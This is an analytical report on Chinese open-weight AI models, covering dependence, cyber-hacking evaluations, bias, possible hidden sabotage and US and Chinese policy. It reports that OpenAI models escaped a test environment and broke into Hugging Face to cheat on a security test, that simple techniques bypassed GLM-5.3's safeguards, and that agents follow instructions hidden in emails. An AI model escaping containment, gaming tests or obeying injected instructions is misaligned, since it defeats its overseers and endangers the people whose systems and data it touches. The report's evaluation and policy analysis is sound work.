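AI use can depend heavily on how well models handle the local language. Microsoft reports that OpenAI's models improved on South Korea's university entrance exam, from 16 for GPT-3.5 to 75 for GPT-4o and 100 for GPT-5. The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% to 30.7% between the two halves of 2025, the largest increase of any country. Microsoft attributes the rise to better Korean, government policy and a craze for AI pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. These OpenAI models were closed, which suggests that a large company can serve a language well without publishing weights if enough paying customers speak it. Few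 companies have that incentive for the smaller languages of Uganda.

### Who can switch the model off?

Customers of a closed model can lose access to it suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic disabled them worldwide and did not restore them until 1 July. A hospital in Kenya that relied on one of them would have had to find a replacement at once because of a dispute it had no part in, while a hospital running a downloaded model could have kept using it.

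Chinese legal scholars make the same argument about their own country's security. According to Cheung and Wang, these scholars think that switching from a foreign closed model to a domestic one would keep the data in China and allow oversight, but that the provider could still cut off anyone who doesn't have the weights.

The protection is strongest for people who run the model on their own machines. Someone who pays a host for access to K3 can lose that host, but can switch to another that offers the same model, which Anthropic's customers could not do. American export controls can also stop a country from buying more B300s, though they don't disable the ones it already has.

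### Free models and paid dependence

Sharma argues that free model weights can still leave a country dependent on China, and compares them with the telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poor countries. In 2006 China's ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national phone network without asking it to liberalise its economy, which no Western lender would do. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded enormous contracts without competition and taken on more than a decade of repayments. It lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some of it.

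Open weights are free, but the chips and cloud services used to run them are not. In 2025, Malaysia's government launched what it called sovereign AI, which was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. It retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, far more than the 5,000 places Xi offered. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, welcomes the influence that sharing models could bring, arguing that countries receiving them will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them.

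Sharma thinks suppliers get the most leverage from the next release, because a country that can't make its own models has to go back to them for better ones. That supply is uncertain, since Z.ai and Moonshot both face delays and Beijing is considering export controls on China's most advanced weights.

The comparison with Ethiopia has a weakness, which Sharma partly concedes. A country can't copy a phone network or replace it quickly, but it can keep a downloaded model indefinitely and fine-tune a rival's model on the same local data. Southeast Asia's main regional models already use a mixture of American and Chinese bases. Sharma calls today's dependence "shallow" and worries that it will deepen as engineers, tools and fine-tuned versions accumulate around Chinese models. That forecast is reasonable, but there is little evidence so far that this is happening. African projects that aim for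 independence also rely heavily on American cloud companies, so avoiding Chinese models would not by itself make them independent. Dependence can also bring benefits, as it did for Ethiopia, which got its phone network.

### Would restricting open weights deepen inequality?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that open models would bring AI to developing countries. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. Organisations elsewhere generally have to run small models on ordinary servers or send their data abroad. Gomes expects that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, more countries will depend on foreign clouds and more people will use unapproved tools that nobody monitors.

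Falling prices may let poor countries buy AI, but a cheap API still sends national data to a foreign company and doesn't let a country adapt models to its own languages and laws. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures that Gomes cites.

Gomes's argument is strongest for small models, which people in poor countries can run. Restricting the largest models would have less direct effect on them, since hardly anyone there can afford half a million dollars a year for a server. But they would still lose the choice between competing hosts, and developers would lose large open models they could distil into better small ones, as DeepSeek did with R1.

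Gomes also accepts that if a ministry can adapt an open model, other people can strip out its safeguards, and favours controls built into chips over limits on publication. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists access for developing regions among the benefits of open models, but doesn't treat those benefits as enough to decide whether a developer should publish a particular frontier model. A ban on publishing only the largest models would do little harm at first to a project like Sunflower, because it could keep the Qwen model it already has. The harm would grow as that model aged, unless developers found other ways to improve small models.

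## What security risks do Chinese open models pose, and how have governments responded?

The case for restricting the largest open models is mostly about security. Critics of Chinese models object that hackers can misuse any capable open model, whoever made it. They also object that a model made under Chinese law may be biased or unsafe even for people who use it honestly. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. If Congress banned American companies from using Chinese models, for example, hackers could still download them.

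### How good are open models at hacking?

Anyone with an open model's weights can remove its safeguards, so the danger of misuse depends mostly on what the model can do.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well and compared their release dates.

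They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks needed only a technical background, while the hardest would normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. The second was an attack on simulated computer networks. The main network had about 20 machines, and a complete attack took 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours.

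The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, makes similar comparisons. CAISI (2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on overall ability and hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers CAISI's earlier test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In the table, Opus is Anthropic's model and GPT-5.2 is OpenAI's.

| Open model | Ability tested | Closed model of similar ability | Lag | Source |
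|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | – | about 8 months | Digital Watch |

The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI didn't try to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, one long network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a hacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though V4 Pro got less far.

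AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not match them in July. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, with 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

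GLM-5.3 came closer a few weeks later. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The delay does not seem to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software flaws by itself, as Mythos Preview had in April.

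Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but CAISI independently judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking so far. Irregular, an AI security company, also found it the strongest open model it had tested, though behind the leading closed models. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

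### Attacks outside the laboratory

Hackers have started using open models in real attacks. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. But many organisations don't follow good security practice, and a model like GLM-5.3 may help attackers find flaws that nobody has fixed.

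A lag helps only if defenders use the time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before models of similar ability became widely available. Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Four to seven months may be long enough for a large software company to fix such flaws, but a hospital with old equipment could easily take longer.

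### Defenders use open models too

The same ability to analyse attacks is useful to their victims. In July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had turned off their safeguards for the test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, which meant showing them real attack commands. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so they blocked the work.

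Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and none of the company's sensitive data had to leave its machines. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) uses the case to argue against an outright American ban on foreign open models, but he also expects people to remove the safeguards from more capable ones and misuse them.

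Closed developers could partly solve Hugging Face's problem by giving trusted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That works best for organisations that have arranged access in advance. A small company that discovers an intrusion can't wait weeks for approval, and it may also lack the hardware to run a large open model.

The companies behind the July 2026 letter on open weights, which Microsoft published, also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They say closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose banning them or imposing "premature restrictions". The letter defends open models in general and doesn't mention China.

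Many of the signatories would make money from what they recommend. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. DoorDash, another signatory, uses Chinese models in its business.

Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI did, but its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts. Uren also repeats a claim from one anonymous source that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby the Trump administration every few months to ban open models. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban. Both sides have a lot of money at stake, so tests by AISI and CAISI deserve more weight than either side's assurances.

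### Are Chinese models biased or insecure?

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values". Developers therefore have a legal reason to train their models to avoid some political subjects or give official answers, and people who download the weights get a model with that training.

In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in its first evaluation of Chinese AI. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Such bias would matter a great deal in a school's history chatbot but probably very little in software that summarises complaints about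 holiday rentals.

Security weaknesses are a more practical concern for businesses. Many companies now use AI agents, which read emails or web pages and act on what they find. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or page to make the agent send out private files, for example. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions (CNAS (2026)).

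CAISI's later results suggest that this isn't inevitable in Chinese models. It found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to such hijacking than the other Chinese open models it had tested, though GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Chinese authorities also have reason to want improvements. In July 2025, a Chinese government research institute tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and rated nine of them medium-risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

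CAISI is not neutral, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" (NIST). Still, CAISI has since published findings that reflect well on Chinese models, so its work is hard to dismiss as propaganda.

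### Could a model contain hidden sabotage?

Some critics fear that a Chinese model could work well for months, then do something harmful when it encountered a particular word or situation. The House committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A programmer might not notice, because the code could still work. The result doesn't show that anyone planned this, since training a model to treat certain subjects differently could have accidentally affected the code it writes.

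Supporters of open models reply that users can inspect the weights and run the model offline. Running it offline is a good answer to the fear that a company's data will end up in China. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), even the House committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces this risk. But running a model offline or on an American server doesn't make the code it writes any more secure.

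Inspection is a weaker answer because researchers can examine billions of weights and still not know how a model will react to every possible request, so a clean result can't rule out sabotage. None of the tests described here found any. A company gets more protection from testing the model on its own work, checking the code it writes and limiting what an agent can do without approval. The same precautions make sense with American models, but Chinese ones raise an extra worry because the Chinese government has power over the developers and might have a reason to use it.

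### What the House committees found

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had investigated for seven months and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool.

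The chairmen concluded that Chinese open models were already common in the American economy but hard to track. They found that businesses chose the models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed models. They attributed much of China's progress to distillation, accused Beijing of using open models to make other countries dependent, and warned that the security risks were growing.

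The evidence that American companies use Chinese models is strong, because it comes largely from the companies themselves. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

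The evidence of danger to these companies is weaker. The chairmen point to a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. The tender shows that China's armed forces find the model useful, but it doesn't show that an American company's copy is unsafe. Chinese military researchers have also used Meta's Llama. Some of the committees' evidence is in a classified annex, which outsiders can't check.

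Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese AI to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. But models are easier to replace than equipment on thousands of phone towers. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that the hardest case would take up to six months. A company must first know that it is using a Chinese model, however, and Cursor's customers had no easy way to discover that Composer 2 was built on one.

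The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product for its buyers. The Cursor case supports this recommendation, which would be useful whatever country a model came from. The chairmen also want the government to test Chinese models systematically and to bar them from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

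Such a ban would protect the government against hidden flaws, but contractors would need alternatives. The committees say the best American open model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese models, so they also recommend a national effort to build better American open models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, thinks the report is important because it shows the risks of America's failure to compete seriously in cheap open models. He expects companies to ignore security to cut costs (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

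### What has Washington done?

In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List were "on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans need a government licence to export to. Uren thought it seemed certain that some Chinese technology companies would be added, but the government does not appear to have added Moonshot by early December.

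Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Listing a company makes it harder for the company to buy American chips, which could slow the development of its next model, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading the models it has already released.

The measures Washington has adopted mostly target Chinese developers rather than users of their models. Three American security agencies issued a joint advisory about distillation in September, and the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad in November. The bill of materials and the ban on federal use were only recommendations when the committees published them, two weeks before this account ends. Members of Congress are also working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give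 US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### China's proposed export controls

The Chinese government has also begun to worry about these models. In July, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced AI, including unreleased models. On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. One stated reason was that AI could write malicious software and attack critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

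The draft would ban some exports completely, including the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Companies could export technologies on the restricted list if they followed the licensing rules. The commerce ministry said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and promised a simpler licensing process for open-source exports.

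Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) confirms that technology that is already public would be exempt. Someone in Brazil could therefore keep using a published model such as Kimi K3, which Beijing could hardly recall anyway. But the exemption might not cover the first release of a new model's weights, since they aren't public until then. If the model contained restricted technology, the developer might need a licence. The simplified process could be a formality, or it could let officials stop a release they considered dangerous.

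Exporters had to start registering some transfers on 16 October, before the rules were final. Six days later, an account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as a sign of greater oversight rather than a retreat from foreign markets. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final rules appear to have come out by early December.

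The draft does not cover access through APIs, websites or apps. If Beijing used the new rules to hold back the best Chinese weights, foreigners could still use those models on computers controlled by Chinese companies. Hackers would find it harder to escape monitoring, which would reduce the danger of misuse. But a foreign business that wanted the newest Chinese model would have to send its data to the developer, and it would lose its best protection against Chinese surveillance, which is running the model offline.
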